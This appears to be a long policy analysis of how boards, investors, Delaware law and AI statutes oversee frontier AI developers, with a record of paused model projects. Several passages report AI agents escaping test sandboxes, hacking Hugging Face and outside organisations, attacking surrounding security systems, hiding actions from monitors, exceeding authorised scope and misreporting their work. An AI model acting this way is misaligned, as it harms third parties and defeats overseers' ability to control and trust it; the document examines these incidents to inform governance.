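Shareholders led by the pension plan of the United Church of Canada asked Alphabet to add AI oversight to the Audit Committee's charter. They complained that the company had removed civil and human rights from its committees' charters when it created a new committee. The board replied that all the directors oversee AI, that they regularly discuss AI strategy at full board meetings, and that broad charters let committees respond to new risks. This argument is reasonable because AI affects most of Alphabet's business, but shared oversight doesn't require any particular director to read the test results.

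The AI proposal received 3.73% of the vote, and the founders' control does not explain why it failed. Alphabet doesn't publish results by class of share, but *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates the outcome without the ten-vote Class B shares by assuming they were all voted as the board recommended. Without those shares, support for the AI proposal rises only to 11.5%, while support for giving every share one vote, which would give outside investors more power over Alphabet, rises from 31.1% to about 96%.

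### Meta

Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive. He has more than 61% of the votes with 14% of the economic interest, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. According to Boardroom Alpha's summary, Meta responded that it has a lead independent director and independent committees, but Zuckerberg can outvote all other shareholders combined on whether those directors keep their seats.

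Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, leaves decisions about a model's risk to senior decision-makers in the company. Meta won't release a model they judge to be "high" risk until it has reduced the danger, and it stops developing a model they judge to be "critical" risk. This is stricter than Google's framework, which has no equivalent rule for training. But the policy gives directors no vote on the classification, so Zuckerberg and the managers who work for him decide whether the rule applies. When Meta delayed its Muse model in 2026, Zuckerberg explained the decision in public.

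Shareholders have tried to get Meta's board more involved. The board opposed a 2026 ballot proposal for a report on how Meta oversees the data it uses for AI, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026). Investors also filed PRI's *Board Oversight of Data Protection Assessment*, which concerned Meta's chatbots. Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI* (2026) reports that shareholders rejected the outside proposals at the 27 May meeting.

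Such proposals cannot pass without Zuckerberg's support. Meta (2026) counted 1.758 billion Class A shares at the meeting, with one vote each, and 342 million Class B shares, with ten votes each. Class B shares had 66% of the votes present, and Zuckerberg owns nearly all of them. A proposal he opposed would have received about 34% of the vote even if every Class A holder had supported it. Most of these proposals are only requests for a report, so passing one would not let directors halt a model.

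### xAI inside SpaceX

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped this status by May 2024 without announcing it. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its mission. The change probably made little practical difference because Musk controlled the directors, but it removed a legal reason they could have used to put safety ahead of profit.

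xAI merged with SpaceX in early 2026. At the time it had billions of dollars of debt and faced scrutiny from regulators because its chatbot had spread sexualised images, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). The directors responsible for xAI's models now also oversee rockets, satellites and a social network, so they have less time for any one of them.

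RTÉ's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO* reports that SpaceX planned a board of nine, with Musk as chairman, chief executive and chief technical officer. SpaceX's *S-1/A* confirms that he has enough votes to elect the entire board. Public shareholders can't easily sue instead, because, according to Wang, the filing includes provisions forcing some disputes into arbitration.

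The August 2025 version of xAI's Risk Management Framework proposes to assign each risk to a staff member, called a risk owner. It gives directors no role in deciding whether a model is safe to train or release.

### Do these boards see the test results?

Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its independent directors have more real power than those at the other three companies. Its board has also assigned responsible AI to a named committee, an arrangement that the shareholders at Alphabet cited as an example to follow. But Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 gives the final decision on a high-risk model to executive officers or people they appoint, so the board may learn about a model only after management has approved it.

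METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of developers including Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. None of these four companies is known to require its directors to review a model's capability evaluations before release.

| Company | Who decides on a dangerous model | The board's published role | Public evidence that directors review capability findings |
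|---|---|---|---|
| Google | A "governance function" that the framework doesn't name | The full board discusses AI strategy; a risk committee covers AI "as needed" | None for individual models |
| Meta | Senior decision-makers (2025) | A committee oversees risk in general (2025) | None |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates (2025) | A committee oversees responsible AI (2025) | None |
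| xAI | Staff, with a "risk owner" for each risk (2025) | SpaceX has published no specific role | None |

Directors may see more than the companies disclose, since board papers are private. They should also receive employees' anonymous safety reports every quarter under California's SB 53. But those reports cover only concerns that employees raise, so they will not include a routine test that worries nobody.

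### Microsoft's rights in OpenAI

After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI Group, slightly more than the OpenAI Foundation did. The Foundation still chooses the directors, so Microsoft's influence comes from contracts. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board for some months after Altman's return, but gave up the position in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

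The two companies announced these terms on 28 October 2025:

- Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after OpenAI reaches AGI.
- Microsoft may use OpenAI's confidential research methods until the end of 2030, or until an expert panel verifies AGI if that comes first. This covers models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal deployment.
- OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft until the panel verifies AGI.

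Microsoft could learn a good deal about undisclosed models through its rights to OpenAI's research. But these rights cover the use of technology, and the announcement did not mention a right to receive safety test results or to stop a model. Microsoft gains commercially when OpenAI's models improve, so it has mixed motives as a safety monitor. It also tested GPT-4 in India before the companies' joint Deployment Safety Board had approved the model, which is a reason not to rely on Microsoft for oversight.

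Before October 2025, OpenAI's board decided alone whether the company had reached AGI. That gave the board a conflict of interest, because a declaration would have limited Microsoft's rights to the new technology. A panel of independent experts now has to confirm any declaration. OpenAI and Microsoft haven't published who sits on the panel, how they choose its members, or what test it will apply. The panel also has no power over safety, so it could confirm that OpenAI had built AGI without asking whether the model was safe to use.

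The panel became less important in April 2026, when OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement again. OpenAI's payments are now capped and continue until 2030 regardless of its technology's progress. The companies did not explain whether the panel's verdict would still end Microsoft's access to research methods.

### Amazon and Google in Anthropic

Amazon and Google have less formal power over Anthropic than one might expect from their investments. The New York Times reported in March 2025, citing court documents, that Google owned 14% of the company, could own no more than 15%, and had no voting rights, no board seat and no right to send a board observer. Since the share offering, both investors have held stock that generally carries no vote.

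These limits prevent two large technology companies, one of them a direct competitor, from pushing Anthropic to release a model early. But neither company could vote as a shareholder to stop a dangerous model if it learned about one.

Both companies also supply Anthropic with computing power, and a supplier can have influence without voting rights. SpaceX has a contract to supply Anthropic with computing power for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios. Musk could make it harder for Anthropic to train its next model by refusing to renew the contract. He could do this for purely commercial reasons, without knowing anything about the model's risks.

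## What does the law require directors to watch?

Directors owe legal duties to the company while they serve, even if a founder with most of the votes can replace them. Anthropic, OpenAI Group and Alphabet are Delaware companies, so Delaware law defines their directors' duties. Texas law governs SpaceX's directors and Washington law governs Microsoft's. Under Delaware law, directors must make a good-faith effort to learn about the company's central legal risks and to respond to warnings about them. They have much more freedom over activities that are dangerous but legal, including a lot of frontier AI research.

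### The business judgment rule

Delaware courts presume that directors who make a business decision are informed, honest and trying to serve the company. A shareholder who sues over a decision has to overcome this presumption, called the business judgment rule. Judges examine how the directors reached the decision, so directors who considered the information reasonably available and acted in good faith are not liable, even if the judge thinks the decision was stupid.

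In a 2009 ruling on Citigroup, the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's company cases, explained why directors don't have to pay whenever they guess wrong about a business risk. Shareholders wanted the bank's directors to pay for its losses on subprime mortgages. The court observed that people who know how a gamble ended tend to exaggerate how predictable the result was. A sensible investment can fail through bad luck, and judges looking back can't reliably tell bad luck from bad judgement. If directors were liable for every wrong guess, they would avoid risks that shareholders want them to take.

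The business judgment rule protects restraint as well as risk-taking. If Anthropic's directors studied a model's test results and delayed its release at a cost of $3 billion, a shareholder would have little chance of winning damages from them. The directors would have much the same protection if they let the release go ahead after the same review.

To overcome the presumption, a shareholder normally has to show gross negligence, which in Delaware company law means something close to recklessness. Even then, the shareholder may not recover damages, because a company's charter can excuse directors from paying them for carelessness. The charter cannot excuse disloyalty or bad faith, so shareholders who sue over poor oversight try to prove one of those.

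### Caremark and Stone v. Ritter

Directors may also fail to act on a problem because they never heard of it. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors had no duty to install a "corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing they had no reason to suspect.

The Court of Chancery took a stricter view in *Caremark* (1996). Employees of Caremark, a health-care company, had allegedly broken a federal law against paying for patient referrals. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors could be liable for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as not even trying to set up a reasonable reporting system.

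The state's Supreme Court adopted his standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about a bank whose employees had violated a federal law on reporting suspicious transactions. Directors breach the duty of oversight if they:

- utterly fail to set up any reporting system or controls; or
- have such a system but consciously fail to monitor it, which leaves them unaware of problems that need their attention.

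Shareholders who rely on the second of these usually allege that the directors ignored warnings, or "red flags", that the system produced, according to *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023).

Both kinds of breach require bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Gross negligence is not enough. Suppose a committee hears that agents keep escaping from tests, discusses the problem and accepts a weak plan from management. If the agents then attack another company, the directors probably haven't breached the duty, because they tried to do their job. They would be much more exposed to liability if they had agreed not to read the report because it might delay a launch.

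Allen called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment. Procedure adds to the difficulty because the claim belongs to the company. A shareholder must first ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile, for instance because most of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. The shareholder must show futility with specific facts at the start of the case, and those facts often come from board papers that Delaware law lets shareholders request.

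### What Blue Bell's and Boeing's directors had failed to do

In 2015 a listeria outbreak linked to ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people, and a shareholder sued the company's directors. The lower court dismissed the case, treating it as a complaint about how well the company's reporting system worked. The Delaware Supreme Court revived it in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019).

Food safety was one of Blue Bell's central legal risks because, as the Delaware Supreme Court noted, the company made only ice cream. According to JD Supra, its board had no food safety committee, no regular process for management to report on food safety, and no schedule for discussing it. Blue Bell pointed out that it had followed federal testing rules, but this did not show that its directors were monitoring food safety.

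The reasoning fits Anthropic and OpenAI better than Alphabet because their businesses depend almost entirely on frontier models. If either company's board had no process for learning about the safety of those models, it would closely resemble Blue Bell's board.

The Boeing case concerned two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. The D&O Diary (2021) reports that Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let most of the shareholders' claims proceed because the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no means of overseeing safety before the first crash and then ignored red flags until the second. No committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the full board did not regularly discuss it. According to the shareholders, directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations and legal problem, when they could have pressed management on whether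 the plane was safe to keep flying.

*Boeing* (2021), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, placed the Boeing ruling in a series of product safety cases in which independent directors might be personally liable. But the courts in the Blue Bell and Boeing cases decided only that the shareholders had alleged enough for their lawsuits to continue, and neither company's directors lost at trial.

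Boeing's shareholders settled for a $237.5 million payment to the company and changes to its governance (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*). Boeing created a board committee on aerospace safety, agreed to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separated the jobs of chief executive and chair. For AI safety, governance changes like these might do more good than a payment.

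### Executives have the duty too

McDonald's shareholders sued the company's directors and its former head of human resources, David Fairhurst, over sexual harassment at the company. In January 2023 the Court of Chancery held that officers, the executives who run a company, also owe a duty of oversight, according to the law firm McCarter & English. The case against Fairhurst could therefore proceed. In March the court dismissed the claims against the directors (Goodwin, 2023). They had responded to the warnings, and the shareholders' complaint about the quality of that response did not establish bad faith.

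Extending the duty to officers makes sense because directors depend on them for information. A head of safety or chief executive who hid an alarming test result could be personally liable. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* describes a January 2026 case against the chief executive of eXp World Holdings. Shareholders accused him of concealing credible reports of sexual assault, and the court refused to dismiss the claim.

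If a chief executive told directors that a dangerous model had passed its safety review when it hadn't, the claim against him might be stronger than any claim against them. The directors could argue in their defense that they had asked and he had misled them. That defense would be weaker if they already had reason to distrust him.

### Why Boeing's next board won

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew off a Boeing plane at about 15,000 feet. Workers had removed its bolts during a repair and not put them back. Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 Zurn dismissed the case.

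By then the board was discussing safety at every meeting. Its new safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The shareholders filled 95 pages of their complaint with reports the directors had received, and argued that nearly all of them were red flags. Zurn replied that treating the reports this way would turn a good reporting system into evidence of disloyalty. Management had told the board, for example, that employees were still certifying work incorrectly and that efforts to fix this had not meaningfully helped. The directors were entitled to leave the problem to management because management was actively working on it.

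A court will treat a warning as a red flag only if the directors saw it. The warning must show that the company is breaking the law or heading for a disaster, and be clear enough that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. It must also resemble the harm that followed, so a general report that staff are inexperienced does not count as a red flag about missing bolts.

These conditions would make it hard to sue OpenAI Group's directors over the Hugging Face attack. Staff noticed early signs, but nothing public shows that the directors heard about them before the attack. The directors now know that agents can escape from a test and break into another company. If they did nothing and it happened again, a shareholder could cite the first attack as a warning that closely matched the harm.

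Some lawyers think the new ruling went further than it had to. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* found the court's approach narrower than that of other recent cases. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* gives a more conventional reading, in which courts examine what a board did and don't assume every disaster is the board's fault. On either reading, directors are safer if they receive regular reports, discuss them and keep minutes. This is a good reason to set up a safety committee, but one could satisfy a court without delaying a model.

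### Is dangerous but lawful research covered?

The *Citigroup* case shows why directors of AI companies might escape the duty altogether. The bank's shareholders listed warnings that they said its directors had ignored, including rising foreclosures and the collapse of several lenders. The board's risk committee had met eleven times in 2006 and twelve times in 2007. The court held that the warnings pointed to a worsening market, not to wrongdoing inside the bank. At most, they showed bad business decisions, so the business judgment rule applied.

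Courts have kept this distinction ever since. Zurn quoted an earlier ruling: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." Directors may decide how much business risk to take, but they may not choose to break the law for profit.

A 2022 Delaware ruling is especially relevant to the theft of model weights. It concerned SolarWinds, a software company whose products hackers had used to reach its customers. The court held that, where no statute or regulation applies, how much effort a company puts into stopping outside criminals is a question of business risk. The judge could imagine holding directors liable in an extreme case, but no Delaware court had ever done so solely for a failure to monitor business risk.

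Training a model to automate AI research is legal. If a board approved it after a short discussion and it caused a catastrophe, the directors could argue that they had accepted a business risk, however foolish. The best reply is that a red flag can warn of a disaster as well as a crime, and that directors who knowingly ignored a serious danger to life were not acting in the company's interest. A judge might find this persuasive after many deaths. But Congress and federal agencies had heavily regulated food and aircraft long before the Blue Bell and Boeing cases, while frontier AI companies have far fewer rules to break.

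The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify because the main federal law that makes breaking into computers a crime requires intent, and no person at OpenAI told the agents to do it. Companies that know their agents might escape will find it harder to argue that a break-in was accidental.

Technical experts on a board don't face a stricter standard than other directors. The *Citigroup* court held that directors with special expertise, or seats on a risk committee, are liable only for bad faith. What they knew and understood is still relevant, so an AI researcher would find it harder to claim they missed what a test result meant. A board observer who isn't a director normally doesn't owe the company a director's duties.

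Lawsuits of this kind also recover only what the company lost. If a model caused $500 billion of damage and its developer bore a quarter of that, shareholders could seek at most $125 billion from the directors, who could not pay it. People harmed outside the company would have to bring their own claims.

No Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk by 14 May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Lawyers at Akerman wrote in Law360's *Operational AI Washing* that there was still no final decision, but that earlier cases provided a blueprint. Those cases do provide one for judging a board that has no reporting system, but they are much less useful when a board reads the reports and continues as before.

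### Suits against directors so far

At least one shareholder suit accuses an AI company's board of ignoring red flags. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports that the plaintiffs, who sued in a California federal court, allege that Google misled the public and unlawfully trained its models on creative works, images and voice recordings, which led to a "tidal wave of litigation". They have an advantage over Citigroup's shareholders because they can point to laws the company may have broken. Their suit concerns copyright and biometric data, not what a model might do if it escaped or malicious people obtained it.

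Elon Musk's failed lawsuit against OpenAI also named Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who had both served as its directors. Musk wanted the court to remove them from their posts, according to tportal's *Počela pravna AI bitka*. He accused them of betraying a charity, not of failing to monitor it.

California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI comes closest to addressing the danger of internal research. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's claim that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment. California did not sue any individual directors. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. OpenAI says it has cooperated,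 and no court has tested the allegations.

If California won, the directors of every company running similar tests would know that careless testing can be illegal. The risk, which they could previously have defended as a business decision, would become a legal risk, and a shareholder could cite the judgment in a later oversight case. No publicly known suit yet accuses directors personally of ignoring a model's dangerous capabilities.

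### What public benefit status adds

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can consider the public's interests if doing so also serves shareholders, at least in the long run. Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as OpenAI Group or Anthropic, must also weigh the interests of people the company materially affects. Those people could include Hugging Face's customers, so the directors can't properly ignore harm to them.

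This balancing duty is hard to enforce. Under Delaware's statute, directors satisfy it if their decision is informed and disinterested, and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. This standard protects nearly any decision with a plausible argument behind it. Unless the company's charter provides otherwise, a director with no conflict of interest who gets the balance wrong has not acted in bad faith for the purpose of damages, so shareholders may get no money even if they win.

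Members of the public cannot sue, because the statute gives them no claim against the directors. Only shareholders with enough stock can:

- In a private company such as OpenAI Group, they need at least 2% of the outstanding shares between them. For every $100 billion the company is worth, that is a stake of about $2 billion.
- In a listed company such as Anthropic, they need 2% or stock worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At the offering price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough.

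The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft each own far more than 2% of OpenAI Group, but neither has an obvious reason to sue directors it could influence in other ways. At Anthropic, an activist with $2 million in shares, or a group of employees, could sue. The 9,410 shares listed for Reed Hastings would not be enough on their own.

Public benefit status therefore does little to make reluctant directors restrain research. The stricter rule for OpenAI's safety decisions comes from its agreements with two attorneys general, not from that status.

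### Statutes, codes and the White House accord

Legislatures can bring AI safety within directors' duty of oversight by making it a legal obligation as well as a business risk. California has done this indirectly through SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. A framework must describe how the company handles catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and how internal governance ensures that staff follow it. A company that violates its framework now violates state law, and directors who knowingly allow this could face an oversight claim.

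But the company writes the framework and can weaken its rules, as long as it publishes each change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Directors could therefore avoid a breach by approving a looser policy. For example, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause dangerous training, it also reduced what California can hold it to.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The act doesn't require directors to see these summaries or approve the framework. It does mention directors in its whistleblower rules, under which employees' reports go to the board. Any director could still ask for a copy of whatever the company sends the state, and management would find it hard to justify refusing.

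The fine is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic brought in about that much revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A finding that the company broke the law is a larger threat to a board, because it could support other lawsuits.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with boards more directly. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assign responsibility for overseeing severe, large-scale risks, which they can do by giving the job to a board committee or another suitable independent body. They also agree to give the overseers enough staff and resources, which OpenAI's critics have asked for. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

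Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The code gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the act. A company that rejects the code has to show this by other means.

New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 focuses on audits of developers' safety practices, but the audit requirement does not appear to be in effect yet. An auditor could give directors evidence prepared by someone other than management, especially if the auditor reported to the board.

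| Rule | What it asks for | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware's duty of oversight | A good-faith effort to monitor central legal risks and respond to red flags | In force; untested on AI safety |
| Delaware's public benefit duty | Balancing profit, public purpose and the people affected | In force; only larger shareholders can sue |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework the company must follow, and summaries of risk from internal use | In force |
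| EU code of practice | Oversight of severe risks by a board committee or other independent body | Voluntary; the AI Act behind it is in force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety plans and reports of incidents | Pending until 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits of safety practices | Pending |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Unenforceable |

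President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Microsoft did not sign it. The Associated Press described the accord as an agreement to "self-police". Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

The accord could still have legal effects if companies carry it out. Once a board committee receives an auditor's reports, its members can no longer claim that they weren't told about the problems those reports describe. If a company announced such a committee but never let it meet, a state could sue for deceiving the public. California already accuses OpenAI of assuring people that its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight while it missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped.

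## Which projects have been stopped or delayed, and who decided?

The law seldom forces directors to stop research that is dangerous but legal, so nearly all the restraint on AI projects so far has been voluntary. In most known cases, only executives are on record as having made the decision. The two exceptions at frontier AI companies are OpenAI, whose Safety and Security Committee formally requested two delays before May 2026, and Anthropic, whose trustees reportedly encouraged the company to restrict the release of Claude Mythos Preview.

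### What ethics boards and staff committees stopped

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018, made up of outside experts who could advise the company but not overrule it. In June 2019 the board recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, because the technology was not reliable enough to justify its use. Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being.

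The board had less success three years later. Axon consulted it about a small police trial of drones carrying Tasers, and the members voted eight to four against the trial. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, then announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. Within days, Axon paused the project and nine of the board's twelve members resigned.

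In 2019 the experts on Axon's advisory board persuaded management to drop its plans. In 2022 management ignored the board's vote and backed down only after a public outcry, and the members who resigned could not threaten to resign again. An advisory board's objection lasts only as long as management accepts it, and even the 2019 success was temporary. The Associated Press reported in December 2025 that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon body cameras with face recognition, about six years after the company had agreed to hold the technology back.

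Google and Microsoft gave similar work to committees of their own executives and staff. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud business had turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to, because the system might reproduce racial and gender bias. Google also blocked new features for reading people's emotions. Microsoft went ahead with software that imitates voices, but restricted who could buy it and required the consent of the person whose voice was imitated. Unlike Axon's experts, these committees could refuse a product, but their members worked for the company whose products they were judging.

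OpenAI's first well-known decision to delay a release involved GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. It published a small version but withheld the full one, citing the risk that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI announced the policy in the company's name, and no record shows that its directors took part in the decision.

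### Anthropic's restrictions

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. Its trustees reportedly encouraged the restriction, which is the best public evidence that they have influenced a particular model. This doesn't show that they made the decision, and management may have intended to restrict the model anyway. The restriction didn't end this line of research, since Scripps News reports that Anthropic has continued to update its Mythos and Fable models.

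Anthropic's next known restraint affected testing. In July it disclosed that Claude had "gained unauthorized access" to outside organisations during tests, CBS News reported. In a post on 31 August, the company said it had halted cyber evaluations by outside organisations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Halting the evaluations made another break-in less likely, but it also cut off a source of outside evidence about the models.

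Amodei's essay of 30 November disclosed three more restraints:

- Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, were not good enough for more capable models.
- It had limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- It had moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January.

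Some reports confused Anthropic's latest model with its next one. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a six-week delay to the public release of the latest model. Scripps News and Nolan make clear that the six weeks apply to training the next model, which does not exist yet.

Six weeks can be a substantial delay in this industry. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, according to Amodei, only a few months often separate the leading American companies. If Anthropic led by three months, it would give up nearly half of its lead. The company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some senior technical leaders, and says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The scale of these steps suggests that the delay was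 not only for show.

As a trial, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop future ones. According to Nolan, Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Amodei attributed the training delay to higher standards and not to an incident, and no specific finding about a model explains it. Rumours had circulated that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to break encryption. Nolan reports that the company had not confirmed them and that some experts thought they were overblown or mistaken. Outsiders can't check Amodei's explanation, but they have no good evidence against it.

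Anthropic also faced outside pressure. More than 100 people protested at its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replied on thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances force its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

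News reports attribute the November decisions to Amodei and the company, and do not mention a board vote or any action by the trust. Amodei also wrote that "we would stop" if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely. Under the company's published policy, management would normally make that judgement.

### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

OpenAI imposed several restraints after the Hugging Face attack, first pausing research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked each type of work separately before letting it resume.

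The company also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. A few days later, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model that did most of the hacking.

In a second finding, on the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in Astra, a model that had played no part in the attack. The next day it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns*, this was one of the first times a developer had publicly held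 back a model's development over security.

The company was partly following its own rules for models at the critical level, so it had less discretion over the pause than Anthropic had over its own in November. Management still decided how to interpret the evidence and which work to stop.

Sam Altman announced the training pause. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). None of OpenAI's three posts about these pauses mentions the board or the Safety and Security Committee, and it is not publicly known whether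 the directors approved the Astra delay.

OpenAI also gave its staff more power to stop work. Under the new monitoring system, a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. A board of part-time directors could not respond that quickly, so it has to rely on staff to pause work in these cases and check later that they did.

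Before releasing Astra, OpenAI ran tests based on the Hugging Face attack. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking capabilities. The results suggest that the delay produced a safer model, or at least that the company waited for better evidence. But OpenAI designed the tests and decided what result was good enough.

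In 2026, OpenAI suspended internal use of a long-horizon model, which is built to keep working on a task for a long time.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The company, which had also disclosed that agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, paused training and other work with its most capable models. According to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

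During the pause, OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to escape from restricted research environments, and some succeeded. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it found no route that the agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. It resumed training on 1 October, after repairs.

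The public did not hear about this until 23 October, 22 days later. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research had reported other weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the repairs. OpenAI set the condition for ending its own pause and also judged whether it had met it. Eleven days may have been enough to do so, but outsiders had only the company's statement to rely on.

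During that pause OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done. It was better than earlier models at persisting with difficult tasks. Beaumont writes that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns, so employees below the chief executive influenced the decision, whether or not any director did.

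In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision but wanted a way to determine how OpenAI had made it. He said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. In the same piece, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli added that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

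His comparison also shows why the case is weak evidence that OpenAI will put safety before profit. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so a purely commercial company might have withheld it too. Anthropic's decision to postpone training a model that could have earned it money is a harder test of whether a company will put safety before profit.

### Meta's delay of Muse

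Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed the launch of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He offered this as an example of a company managing its own risks, and implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown. Meta's directors may have discussed or even recommended the delay, but they would have needed his agreement because he controls most of the shareholder votes.

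### The record so far

The table lists restraints whose approximate date and subject are public. "None known" in the last column means there is no public evidence that the body acted.

| Date | What the company restrained | Reason given | Length or outcome | On record as deciding | Role of a board, trust or committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI: release of the full GPT-2 | Fake news, spam and impersonation | About nine months | OpenAI | None known |
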